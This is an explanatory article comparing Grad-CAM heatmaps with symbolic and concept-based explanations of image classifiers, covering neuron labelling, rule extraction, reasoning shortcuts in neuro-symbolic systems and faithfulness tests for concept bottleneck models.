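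Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process. The pictures that accompany a rule don't reconstruct that process either. FLUENT covers one patch at a time and highlights the patch whose covering most lowers the concept predictor's score. The highlight on a green thorax therefore shows where that predictor detected green, but the classifier may have used the flower. The paper reports no comparison with Grad-CAM and leaves a user study, with heatmaps as one of the alternatives, to future work.

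## Symbolic descriptions of neurons and rules in an ordinary CNN

In the CLEVR-Hans comparison, the heatmap and the table of attributes explained two different classifiers. Other methods describe parts of an ordinary trained CNN in words or rules, so a Grad-CAM map and a symbolic description can be made for the same network.

Some of these methods describe neurons and others describe filters. A neuron here is one unit of a fully connected layer and produces one number for each image. A filter produces a feature map, so researchers first reduce the map to one number, such as its average.

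### Concept induction

Concept induction searches for a logical description that is true of one set of examples and false of another. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron*, applied it to a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, highway and street. The group, mostly at Kansas State University, studied a fully connected layer of 64 neurons near the network's output. The procedure has four steps for each neuron:

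1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network. Those that bring the neuron to at least 80% of its highest activation become positive examples, and those that bring it to 20% or less become negative examples.
2. Link the photographs to background knowledge. The collection, ADE20K, lists the objects in each photograph, and a program matches their names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The network itself never receives these lists.
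3. Search the hierarchy for the description that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
4. Test the description on new photographs from Google Images.

The search ranks a description $E$ by its coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{positives that fit } E \;+\; \text{negatives that do not}}{\text{all examples}}$$

A poor description can have high coverage if most examples are negative, because a description that fits no image is correct for every negative. For neuron 1, the third-best description was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993. But only 48% of the new photographs found with those words activated the neuron, so the last step, testing descriptions on new photographs, is essential.

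The best description for neuron 1 was "cross_walk". Dalal and colleagues found 233 new pictures with that keyword and used 186 of them for a first check. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, which was above the 80% they required to confirm a label. They used the other 47 pictures for a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The neuron's average activation was 4.17 for these pictures and 0.67 for pictures found with other labels.

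### Labels from logic, CLIP and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose a label for each neuron from 20,000 common English words. For the other source, they gave the language model GPT-4 the lists of objects in the positive and negative photographs, but not the photographs themselves, and it suggested what distinguished the two groups. They then tested all the labels in the same way on new pictures.

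| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label (of 64) | Neurons that also passed the Mann-Whitney test | Distinct labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |

Concept induction produced the largest number of different labels, while GPT-4 labelled the most neurons. The researchers emphasise the number of different labels, which is reasonable if the aim is a varied vocabulary, but someone who wants to interpret as many neurons as possible would prefer GPT-4. Every method left more than half of the neurons without a confirmed label.

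The researchers also checked whether a linear classifier could detect each suggested concept from the activations of all 64 neurons. The average accuracy was 91.5% for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4. They then took only the best 22 concepts from concept induction, which raised its average to 96.0%, and concluded that it was superior. This comparison isn't fair, because the CLIP-Dissect average still included its worst concepts. The original averages for concept induction and CLIP-Dissect were nearly equal.

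A confirmed label can also be a poor guide to what is in a picture. Neuron 1 activated for 28.9% of the pictures found with other labels, and the 80% rule ignores these. Suppose that one photograph in ten shows a crosswalk. The share of activating photographs that really show one is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.887}{0.1 \times 0.887 + 0.9 \times 0.289} \approx 0.25$$

so three out of four activations would come from something else. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, respond to this problem by giving each label an error margin, which tells the user how likely it is that an activating image really fits the label. They consider it natural for one neuron to react to several things, since a network may spread information over groups of neurons. They also asked crowdworkers to judge the labels. People found GPT-4's labels easier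 to understand than those from concept induction, and labels written by humans were best of all. This is evidence about plausibility only.

### Edges and textures in agricultural networks

Object names are of little use for describing a network that relies on the background of a picture. In earlier work, researchers cut 20-by-20-pixel patches from agricultural photographs, most showing little or none of the plant, and found that trained CNNs could often still classify them. The average accuracy was 91% on WeedCrop, a collection with two classes. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) replaces the object names with measurements of edges, texture and shape to find out which properties of such patches the networks respond to. It divides each measurement into intervals, so a description might be that one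 measure of texture lies between 0.105 and 0.150.

The study covered five collections, four CNN architectures, three depths in each network and five patch positions. In each layer, the researchers selected 50 channels whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence. They searched for descriptions with 70% of the patches and tested them on the rest. To count as validated, a description had to pass the Mann-Whitney test and have an effect size (Cliff's delta) of at least 0.33:

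$$\delta = \Pr(a^+ > a^-) - \Pr(a^+ < a^-)$$

Here $a^+$ is the channel's activation for a random patch that fits the description, and $a^-$ is its activation for a random patch that does not. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.33 means the fitting patch has the higher activation about two thirds of the time.

Of 105,000 combinations of a channel and a family of measurements, 48,013 produced a testable description. The researchers validated 13,164 of these, or 27.4%. The average validation rate was 40.2% at the middle layers, 26.9% at the next depth and 12.0% at the deepest layers.

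Part of this decline comes from the choice of tests. Measures of edges and Gabor texture (which records stripes at different scales and directions) had the highest rates, 64.5% and 60.9%, but the researchers tested them only at the middle layers, after asking a language model, Claude Sonnet, which measurements suited which layers. Tamura texture, which includes properties such as coarseness, is a better guide because they tested it at all three depths. Its rate still fell, but more gradually, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then to 33.6%. Despite the low rate at the deepest layers, those channels may still have describable meanings, because they may respond to objects or parts of objects, which this vocabulary did not cover.

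The validation rate did not rise with the networks' reliance on context. The table compares the validation rate with how far the networks' accuracy on patches exceeded chance.

| Collection | Patch accuracy above chance (percentage points) | Validated descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5 |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0 |
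| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1. Five collections are too few to rule out a relationship, but there was little reason to expect one. The validation rate measures how often channels respond to a property the researchers can describe, and a channel can respond to soil texture even if the classifier does not rely on soil.

### From filters to rules

Rule extraction describes how a network combines its filters, as well as what each one responds to. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) approximates the upper layers of a CNN with logical rules about which filters are active. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) builds on this idea with a different rule learner and names the filters automatically.

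NeSyFOLD starts with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and turns each into a predicate, a statement that is true or false of an image. For image $i$ and channel $k$, it computes the overall strength of the feature map and compares it with a threshold for that channel:

$$a_{ik} = \sqrt{\sum_{p} \big(A^{k}_{p}(i)\big)^2}, \qquad \theta_k = 0.6\,\bar a_k + 0.7\,s_k$$

Here $p$ runs over the grid positions, and $\bar a_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the strengths over the training images. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the threshold is 9.5. A strength of 9.4 makes the predicate false, while 9.6 and 40 make it true. ERIC uses the mean strength as its threshold and measures strength by adding up absolute values.

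Grad-CAM adds the channels together into a heatmap of positions in the image. This step keeps the channels separate but discards the positions, so a rule can include a bathtub but can't show where it is in the photograph.

The rule learner receives a table with one row per image and one column per channel. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers many images of a class and few others. It then treats the wrongly covered images as a new learning problem to find exceptions. An illustrative rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, unless an exception applies. The finished rules form an ordered list. ERIC instead grows a decision tree and turns each path from root to leaf into a rule.

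At first, the rules contain only channel numbers. Townsend and colleagues named the channels by looking at the ten images that activated each one most strongly. Some names, such as "crowd", were easy to find, but they called one channel "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. Another channel's images had no obvious common feature, and they called it "TreesMisc".

NeSyFOLD automates the naming with photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. For each channel, it takes the ten images with the strongest feature maps, enlarges each map to mark an area of the photograph, and calculates how much of that area each kind of object fills. It names the channel after the highest-scoring object and any others within a set margin of that score. For example, if cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the margin is 0.1, the name combines "cabinets" and "door".

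This procedure infers a concept from a marked area, as people do when they read a heatmap. A channel that responds to grey might mark the road in all ten photographs and get the name "road", because the annotations name objects, not colours. Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by looking at the marked areas in correctly classified test images. They counted a name as right if at least one of its concepts was visible there, so names that listed more concepts did better. The name "road" for a channel that responds to grey would pass this check whenever the grey surface was a road.

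A CNN filter may have learned more than one concept, so Padalkar and colleagues allow several concepts per name. Several filters can also respond to the same thing, so a later version of the system, described in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024), groups filters with similar feature maps before learning the rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore oversimplifies when it describes CNNs as suitable for rule extraction because individual filters naturally detect local visual concepts.

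### How closely the rules match the network

Fidelity here is the share of images for which the rules and the network give the same answer. Padalkar and colleagues measured it for a VGG-16 trained on different numbers of scenes and on 43 kinds of traffic sign. The ERIC figures come from earlier papers, so the two systems did not explain the same trained networks.

| Task | Network accuracy | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | ERIC fidelity |
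|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 5 scenes | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10 scenes | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The rules summarize the network well when there are two scene classes, but with ten they disagree with it on more than half of the images, and a rule that leads to "bedroom" can't explain why the network answered "hotel room". Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the information lost in converting feature maps to true or false values. NeSyFOLD can also replace the network's later layers with the rules. The rules then describe the new classifier's reasoning exactly, but its accuracy on ten classes is 42%, compared with 70% for the original network.

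When the network is retrained so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class, the average number of conditions in the rules falls from 120 to 36, and average fidelity rises slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80. But the rules then explain the retrained network rather than the original, just as CAM explains the rebuilt VGG.

ERIC's rules and the original network can have similar accuracy but classify many images differently, so Townsend and colleagues measured fidelity separately. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the rules had a test accuracy of 81.4% and the network 81.5%. If their mistakes fell on entirely different images, they would disagree on 37% of the test images.

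Their rules can include the absence of a feature as a condition, which a heatmap shows badly. In one case, the network and the rules both misclassified a photograph of a forest road as a desert road. The rule that applied required grass and the absence of three kinds of tree feature. The photograph contained trees, but perhaps too few to activate the channels for those features. A Grad-CAM map would have had no place to mark for the missing features. The shared mistake is some evidence that the rule explains the network's error, though the network could have made it for another reason.

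### Words for a heatmap

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, keep the information about channels that Grad-CAM loses in its sum. For each channel, they collect the images with the strongest and weakest average responses and use CLIP to represent each image as a list of numbers. They then find the direction $\mathbf{p}_j$ in CLIP's representation that best separates the strong images from the weak ones. For one photograph and one class, they add up these directions:

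$$\mathbf{T}^c = \sum_j w_j^c \, a_j \, \mathbf{p}_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the average response of channel $j$, and $w_j^c$ is its weight from Grad-CAM or a related method. Finally, they choose a few words whose CLIP representations together come closest to $\mathbf{T}^c$.

This can distinguish the models that had the same heatmap for a grey cube. Both channels respond equally to the cube, so a model with weights (1, 0) gives a multiple of the direction for grey, and one with weights (0, 1) gives a multiple of the direction for cubes. As with TCAV, the direction for grey is unreliable if all its example images show grey cubes.

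Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the difference on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. They trained two linear classifiers on the same frozen network, one for shape and one for colour. For a blue cube, the two Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, but TextCAM gave "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. For a red ball, it gave "ball" and "red". The four combinations were equally common in training, so neither classifier could succeed by using the other's property. This makes the example convincing, although the method had to choose from only six words. This check isn't possible with ordinary photographs. For an American egret, the words included "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked", which are plausible but might describe what CLIP associates with egrets rather than what the network used.

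In their agricultural study, Dalal and colleagues write that methods such as Grad-CAM "show where the model looks, but not what it has learned to represent". This is true of a single finished heatmap, but the channel weights used to compute it contain more information, which TextCAM uses to produce words. The claim also compares explanations of different things. A heatmap explains one prediction, while a neuron's label describes its responses across many images and does not show where the evidence was in a particular photograph.

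The agricultural study asserts a contrast with Grad-CAM but did not run Grad-CAM to test it. Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD only with ERIC and merely note that heatmap methods produce no rules. Townsend and colleagues left comparisons with other methods to future work, and the scene study compared its labels with those from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, both as a source of weights and for comparison, and their pair of nearly identical maps is the only direct evidence in these papers for the contrast.

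### Responding to a concept and using it

A neuron can respond reliably to crosswalks without affecting the network's answer. Suppose that the output layer of the scene classifier takes a weighted sum of the 64 neurons:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{n=1}^{64} w_n^c \, a_n$$

The crosswalk neuron had an average activation of 4.17 on the pictures of crosswalks. If its weight for "street" is 0.5, it adds about 2.1 to the "street" score, but if the weight is 0, it adds nothing. The label "cross_walk" would pass the tests with new pictures equally well in both cases, because those tests don't involve the output weights.

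Even a neuron with large weights may not affect the prediction. If its weight is 0.5 for all ten scenes, every score rises by the same amount and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Two crosswalk neurons with opposite weights can also cancel each other out. A middle-layer channel's response can disappear in more ways. For example, the channel may feed only into later units whose totals remain negative, which the ReLU sets to zero whether or not the channel responds.

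Selecting channels that correlate with the network's confidence, as in the agricultural study, doesn't show that the network uses them. A sharp photograph may activate an edge channel and also be easier to classify, even if the network never uses that channel. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations do not establish which features influence the classification. They suggest changing or removing a feature and checking whether the prediction changes.

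Extracted rules are more closely tied to the network's decision because they have to predict its answer, but they can still include the wrong filter. If a grey filter and a cube filter are active for exactly the same training images, the rule learner can't distinguish them and may put the grey filter in the rule, even if the network uses only the cube filter.

Both TCAV and TextCAM take account of the class score, TCAV through its gradient and TextCAM through the channel weights. A more direct test is to set the neuron to zero and rerun the later layers, as Ablation-CAM does with whole feature maps. If the score for "street" falls, the network used that neuron's response to the photograph. But the neuron also activates for other things, so it may not have been responding to a crosswalk. If the score stays the same, the network could still be using the crosswalk, because another neuron may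 be supplying the same information.

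## Whether concept-level explanations are themselves faithful

A neuro-symbolic system can apply its rules correctly and still give a false reason for its answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The rule is fixed, and the network learns its concepts only from dashcam pictures labelled "stop" or "go". If the network activates "red light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights, the rule still produces the right action for every picture. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation wrongly cites a red light.

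A heatmap might expose this mistake, because a faithful map of the evidence for "red light" would highlight the woman, and anyone who saw it would know the word was wrong.

Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases like this, where a system's predictions are accurate and follow its rules but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Shortcuts matter when a person reads the explanation or reuses the concepts, though they are harmless if someone needs only correct labels for familiar kinds of pictures. For example, if an ambulance used the same network with a rule that allowed it to pass red lights in an emergency, it might drive on with pedestrians in the road.

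### Two inverted digits

A smaller example uses two pictures, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The system is given the XOR rule but has to learn to recognize the digits, with only the XOR labels to train on. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right.

| True digits | Digits the network reads | True label | Predicted label |
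|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the second row, the system would explain that the first digit is 1 and the second is 0, so they differ. Both premises are false, but the conclusion is true. More training pictures would not help, because the table already covers every case.

The number of possible shortcuts depends on how the network reads the pictures. If it processes both pictures together, it can read each of the four true pairs as any of the four, which allows $4^4 = 256$ readings. The labels stay correct as long as it reads (0, 0) and (1, 1) each as either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and reads (0, 1) and (1, 0) each as either (0, 1) or (1, 0). This leaves $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ readings, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One of the 15 always reads the first digit as 0.

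If the network processes each picture separately and in the same way, only four readings are possible: correct, inverted, always 0 and always 1. The last two make every XOR equal to 0, which contradicts the labels, so inversion is the only shortcut left. Replacing XOR with the sum rules out inversion too, because an inverted network would read 0 + 0 as 1 + 1 and predict 2.

### When the labels determine the concepts

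Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts in general with the formula

$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} - 1$$

Here $g$ is a combination of true concepts, $\alpha$ is a way of reading them that the network could learn, and $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts into a label. The bracket is 1 if the reading gives the correct label for every training example and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct reading from the count.

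Better training data can reduce $N$. A system that learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out any misreading of these digits, because the first determines the 5 and the other sums then determine the 4, the 3 and the 2.

A second task that uses the same concepts can also help. Marconato and colleagues propose that the system predict the product as well as the sum. This rules out the earlier shortcut, which would give a product of 18 instead of 20. But a network that swaps 2 and 3 still gets a sum of 5 and a product of 6, so their claim that only the correct reading would remain for the two original examples is a slip.

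Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that if there are no shortcuts, meaning the labels allow only one reading of the concepts, any model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts, up to harmless changes such as reordering them. The result covers models that must also learn the rule linking concepts to labels. The proof assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that a model can't become more certain of a label by dividing its probability among concepts that lead to different labels.

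The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the XOR example with separate pictures, a single labelled 0 would rule out the inversion. But in the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, concept labels removed all shortcuts in tasks with digits and simple scenes, but not in a driving task with real photographs. The neuro-symbolic classifier for CLEVR-Hans benefited from this remedy, since its Slot Attention module learned from labelled attributes.

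Other remedies need no concept labels but are less reliable. One is to make the network redraw the picture from its concepts. This makes the network less likely to merge different digits, but it doesn't prevent the XOR inversion, because a network that always labels a 0 as a 1 can still redraw it as a 0.

Label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, but a developer without concept labels can look for one by training several networks and comparing their concepts. If one network identifies the digits 0 and 1 correctly and another swaps them, averaging their predictions gives each digit a probability of 0.5, even though both networks get every label right. This disagreement shows that the labels don't determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. A single system's probabilities usually don't reveal the problem, since these systems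 tend to assign very high probabilities even to wrong concepts.

### Correct labels and poor concepts

To see whether trained systems learn shortcuts, Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic. They gave it the correct rules but no concept labels. They also trained a concept bottleneck model without concept labels, which had to learn the step from concepts to labels as well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

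| Task | System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum of two digits | Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd or even? | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Is the sum odd or even? | Bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Class of a CLEVR scene | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Class of a CLEVR scene | Bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Both systems learned the right concepts in the sum task, which has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately, as it did here. In the odd-or-even task, a network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 without changing any label. DeepProbLog's labels were nearly perfect in this task and its rule was correct, but its concepts were poor, so judging its explanations by the accuracy of its answers would have been misleading.

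In another experiment, the bottleneck model's training data included no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Its label score was 0.99 on the kinds of pair in the training data and 0.01 on the missing kind. A model could produce this pattern by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's. Odd then even gives the correct answer, 1 − 0 = 1, but even then odd gives 0 − 1 = −1.

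Labelling all the concepts raised the score on the missing pairs to only 0.40. The score reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the final step directly on true concepts and their labels. So a model can have reasonably good concepts and still combine them wrongly.

These results show that shortcuts occur in practice, but two of the three tasks were designed to allow many of them. On driving photographs, DeepProbLog scored 0.69 for labels and 0.44 for concepts, which is less clear evidence of a shortcut because the label score was also poor. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

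### Bird concepts that are not in the picture

Concept bottleneck models usually learn from pictures in which people have labelled every concept, which is expensive. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is a cheaper version that starts from a trained CNN. For each concept, the developer finds a concept activation vector $v_j$, as in TCAV. The model then computes

$$\hat u_j = v_j \cdot h, \qquad y^c = b^c + \sum_j \theta_j^c \, \hat u_j$$

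where $h$ is the list of average channel responses, $\hat u_j$ is the value of concept $j$, $\theta_j^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant. The contribution of a concept is $\theta_j^c \hat u_j$. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score, so there is no doubt about how much each one mattered. The doubt is whether $\hat u_j$ measures the property that the concept is named after.

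Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked the faithfulness of concept-level explanations on CUB, a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. The photographs are annotated with 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They built a post-hoc bottleneck model on a ResNet-18 and compared the most important concepts for each prediction with the annotations.

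The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of the test photographs, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. Of the top five concepts for correctly classified photographs, 45.8% were present. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat", and "black throat" came fourth. For a brown pelican, all of the top five concepts were wrong, including a bill shorter than its head.

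Some of these apparent errors may come from the ranking. If "white throat" has a value of −2 and a weight of −3, it contributes +6, because the lack of a white throat supports the class. The concept would then rank highly and count as an error in the test, because the bird has no white throat. A user who sees only the words "white throat" would still be misled. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their values alone, the top concept was present in 85.4% of the correctly classified photographs, which is consistent with the ranking causing some of the errors but doesn't prove it.

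Another cause is that concepts tend to occur together. Aysel and colleagues give the example of hooves, which are common among four-legged animals that eat grass. A vector trained on pictures of hoofed animals may respond to legs or pasture. The explanation for a picture of a cow standing in long grass would then include hooves, giving the vector's contribution correctly but under the wrong concept name.

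### Checking concepts with heatmaps

Aysel and colleagues also tested whether the model found each concept in the right place. They did not use Grad-CAM for this. Instead, they made a map for each concept by weighting the last feature maps with the concept's vector:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} v_{jk} A^k$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body, and in another, the map for "blue crown" marked an area around the leg.

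For the full test, the researchers matched 89 of the concepts to body parts whose centres are marked in the photographs. They then checked whether the centre of the matching part lay in the hottest area of the map for the most important concept. The last column of the table gives the result expected from marking pixels at random.

| Share of the photograph marked | Centre inside the marked area (%) | Random marking (%) |
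|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| One quarter | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| One half | 59.0 | 50.0 |

The maps did only a little better than chance. However, this judges concept explanations by heatmaps, and the heatmaps may be misleading too.

The formula correctly divides the concept's value among the grid positions, as CAM does, because the CNN averages its feature maps before the concept vectors are applied, so the average of $F_j$ over the grid is exactly $\hat u_j / d$. But each position can draw on a large part of the photograph, so a position over the body may have a high value because of the leg. The test therefore shows that the marked places seldom match the named parts, but it does not show that the model ignored those parts. Painting out the leg and measuring the change in the value of "grey leg" would be a more direct test.

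Aysel and colleagues describe their measures as sanity checks, not as tests of how useful the explanations are. They expect a bottleneck model trained on labels for every image to do better. Their results are strong evidence against taking the concept names literally in the model they tested, but they do not apply to every bottleneck model.

### An attempt to enforce location

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to build the connection between concepts and image locations into the model. A small layer turns the image features into a map for each concept. An attention step combines these maps with a summary of how well the whole image matches each concept, and a linear layer predicts the class from the result. Training rewards correct classes and concepts and penalises diffuse maps.

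The researchers want each map to contain enough evidence for its own concept. If $S_i$ is the map for concept $i$ and $f$ gives the concept values, the requirement is

$$\arg\max_j f(x \odot S_i)_j = i$$

Masking the picture with the map for "horn" should make "horn" the strongest concept. This tests whether the model is consistent with itself, but not whether the concept's name is correct. A model that labels ears "horn" would pass as long as its map for "horn" marked the ears.

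Zhang and colleagues checked the maps against the actual concepts in RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs with outlines of 18 attributes. They compared SL-CBM with a post-hoc bottleneck model and with CSS, a bottleneck model built on CLIP. All three models in the table use vision transformers, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Source of the maps | Concept accuracy | IoU | Compact IoU |
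|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Grad-CAM | 39.97 | 4.65 | 13.87 |
| CSS | Grad-CAM | 85.69 | 17.13 | 39.32 |
| SL-CBM | Built into the model | 90.16 | 16.21 | 44.57 |

SL-CBM had the most accurate concepts, but its maps scored no better than those of CSS on ordinary IoU, which measures overlap with the true outlines. It led only on compact IoU, which divides the overlap by the marked area alone. Compact IoU ignores any part of the object that the map misses, so a map that marked a single position on a horn would score 100%. The measure therefore favours a model that learned to produce concise maps.

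The comparison also varies both the model and the mapping method, because Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the two older models and SL-CBM's own maps for SL-CBM. A poor Grad-CAM map of CSS might mean that CSS takes its evidence for "horn" from the wrong place, or that Grad-CAM misrepresents CSS. The second possibility is serious for vision transformers, where researchers must first choose which internal values to treat as feature maps. Applying Grad-CAM to SL-CBM as well would have helped separate the effect of the model from that of the mapping method.

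SL-CBM's own maps are not guaranteed to be faithful either. The maps feed into the model's prediction, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as inherently tied to its reasoning. But the class map is a weighted sum of the concept maps, while the class score depends on the output of the attention step, so the class map's values need not add up to the class score.

Masking tests give SL-CBM better support. Average gain measures how much the model's confidence rises when the map masks the image. SL-CBM's concept maps had an average gain of 13.36% on RIVAL-10 and 10.6% on CUB, compared with 10.53% and 9.0% for CSS. Like other masking tests, these give the model unnatural pictures, and they still compare different models with different kinds of map.

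The same difficulty affects earlier criticism of bottleneck models. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that found poorly localised concepts, one using integrated gradients and the other using layer-wise relevance propagation, and a third that proposed using Grad-CAM to evaluate how trustworthy the concepts are. If different map methods agree, the fault is more likely to lie in the concepts, but a wrong map can still make a correct concept look misplaced.

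### Concepts found after training

Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and look for concepts in its activations without any concept labels. One of them, CRAFT, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. The activations for many image patches form a table $H$, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and the method looks for two smaller tables with no negative values:

$$H \approx U V$$

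Each row of $V$ is a concept, meaning a pattern across channels, and $U$ contains the strength of each concept in each patch. If two patches of grey cubes have activations (2, 2) and (4, 4) in a grey channel and a cube channel, a single concept, (1, 1), describes both, with strengths of 2 and 4. Someone looking at the patches might call this concept "cube", although grey contributes equally to it.

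CRAFT repeats the factorisation at earlier layers to divide concepts into sub-concepts. It estimates each concept's importance with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output varies when the concept's strength varies. To test these estimates, its developers set the concepts ranked most important to zero, rebuilt the activations and recorded the change in the class score.

CRAFT's concept deletion test resembles the deletion test for heatmaps, but their results are not comparable. The Grad-CAM test removes pixels and reruns the whole network, while the CRAFT test removes a pattern of activations and reruns only the later layers. Removing one concept out of ten is not the same as removing a tenth of the pixels, since the concept may be spread over the whole image. A steeper fall in the class score for CRAFT would therefore not show that its explanation was more faithful than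 Grad-CAM's. Converting CRAFT's concepts into heatmaps would allow the same pixel test for both, but it would not test the concepts' names.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for concepts because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and can produce activations that no real image would cause.

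Their alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), leaves the activations alone. A surrogate is a simple calculation that tries to predict the network's output from the explanation. In SURF, it multiplies the strength of each concept by its stated importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat y^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^c \, P_k^c(h)$$

Here $h$ is the network's final representation of the picture, $P_k^c(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $c$, and $\alpha_k^c$ is its importance. For example, if "sail" has a strength of 2 and an importance of 3, and "hull" has a strength of 1 and an importance of 4, the surrogate predicts a score of 10 for "boat". If the network's own score for "boat" is 4, the explanation is not faithful. SURF makes this comparison for all classes, not just the predicted one.

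Older measures used more complicated surrogates. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's own last layer, so it doesn't use the concepts' stated importances. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. Such a network may recover the right answer from concepts that a person would find uninformative.

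Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures by giving them explanations of known quality. They started with an exact explanation, then randomised the importances, and then the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a lower faithfulness score at each step. The test is similar to randomising a network's weights to test a heatmap method, but it changes the explanation rather than the network.

ICE's measure failed the check because it never uses the importances, so it gave a perfect score to the explanation with random ones. By one version of ConceptSHAP's measure, the surrogate chose the right top class for 9.0% of inputs with the exact explanation and 97.6% with the completely random one.

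The SURF error was zero for the exact explanation and rose to an average of 2.70 per class score with random importances. Kumar and Ahuja report that SURF also behaved as expected in the fully random case. The surrogate with random importances still had a top-class score of 97.5%, but the rank correlation between its outputs and the network's was only 0.13. Checking only the predicted class would have missed most of the error, which is a good reason to compare all the classes.

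Kumar and Ahuja benchmarked existing methods across several tasks and network architectures and found that many methods with visually convincing concepts were not faithful, including some that had done well on earlier measures. A poor SURF score does not prove that CRAFT found the wrong concepts, since CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis and were never meant to be multiplied by concept strengths and added up. But a user who sees a list of concepts and importances has no other simple way to get from the list to the network's answer.

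An uninformative explanation can also get a perfect SURF score. The exact explanation in the randomisation check treats the last layer's weights for each class as a single concept, so the only concept for "boat" would be the network's own direction for "boat". The calculation is exact, but it doesn't show whether the network used sails, hulls or water.

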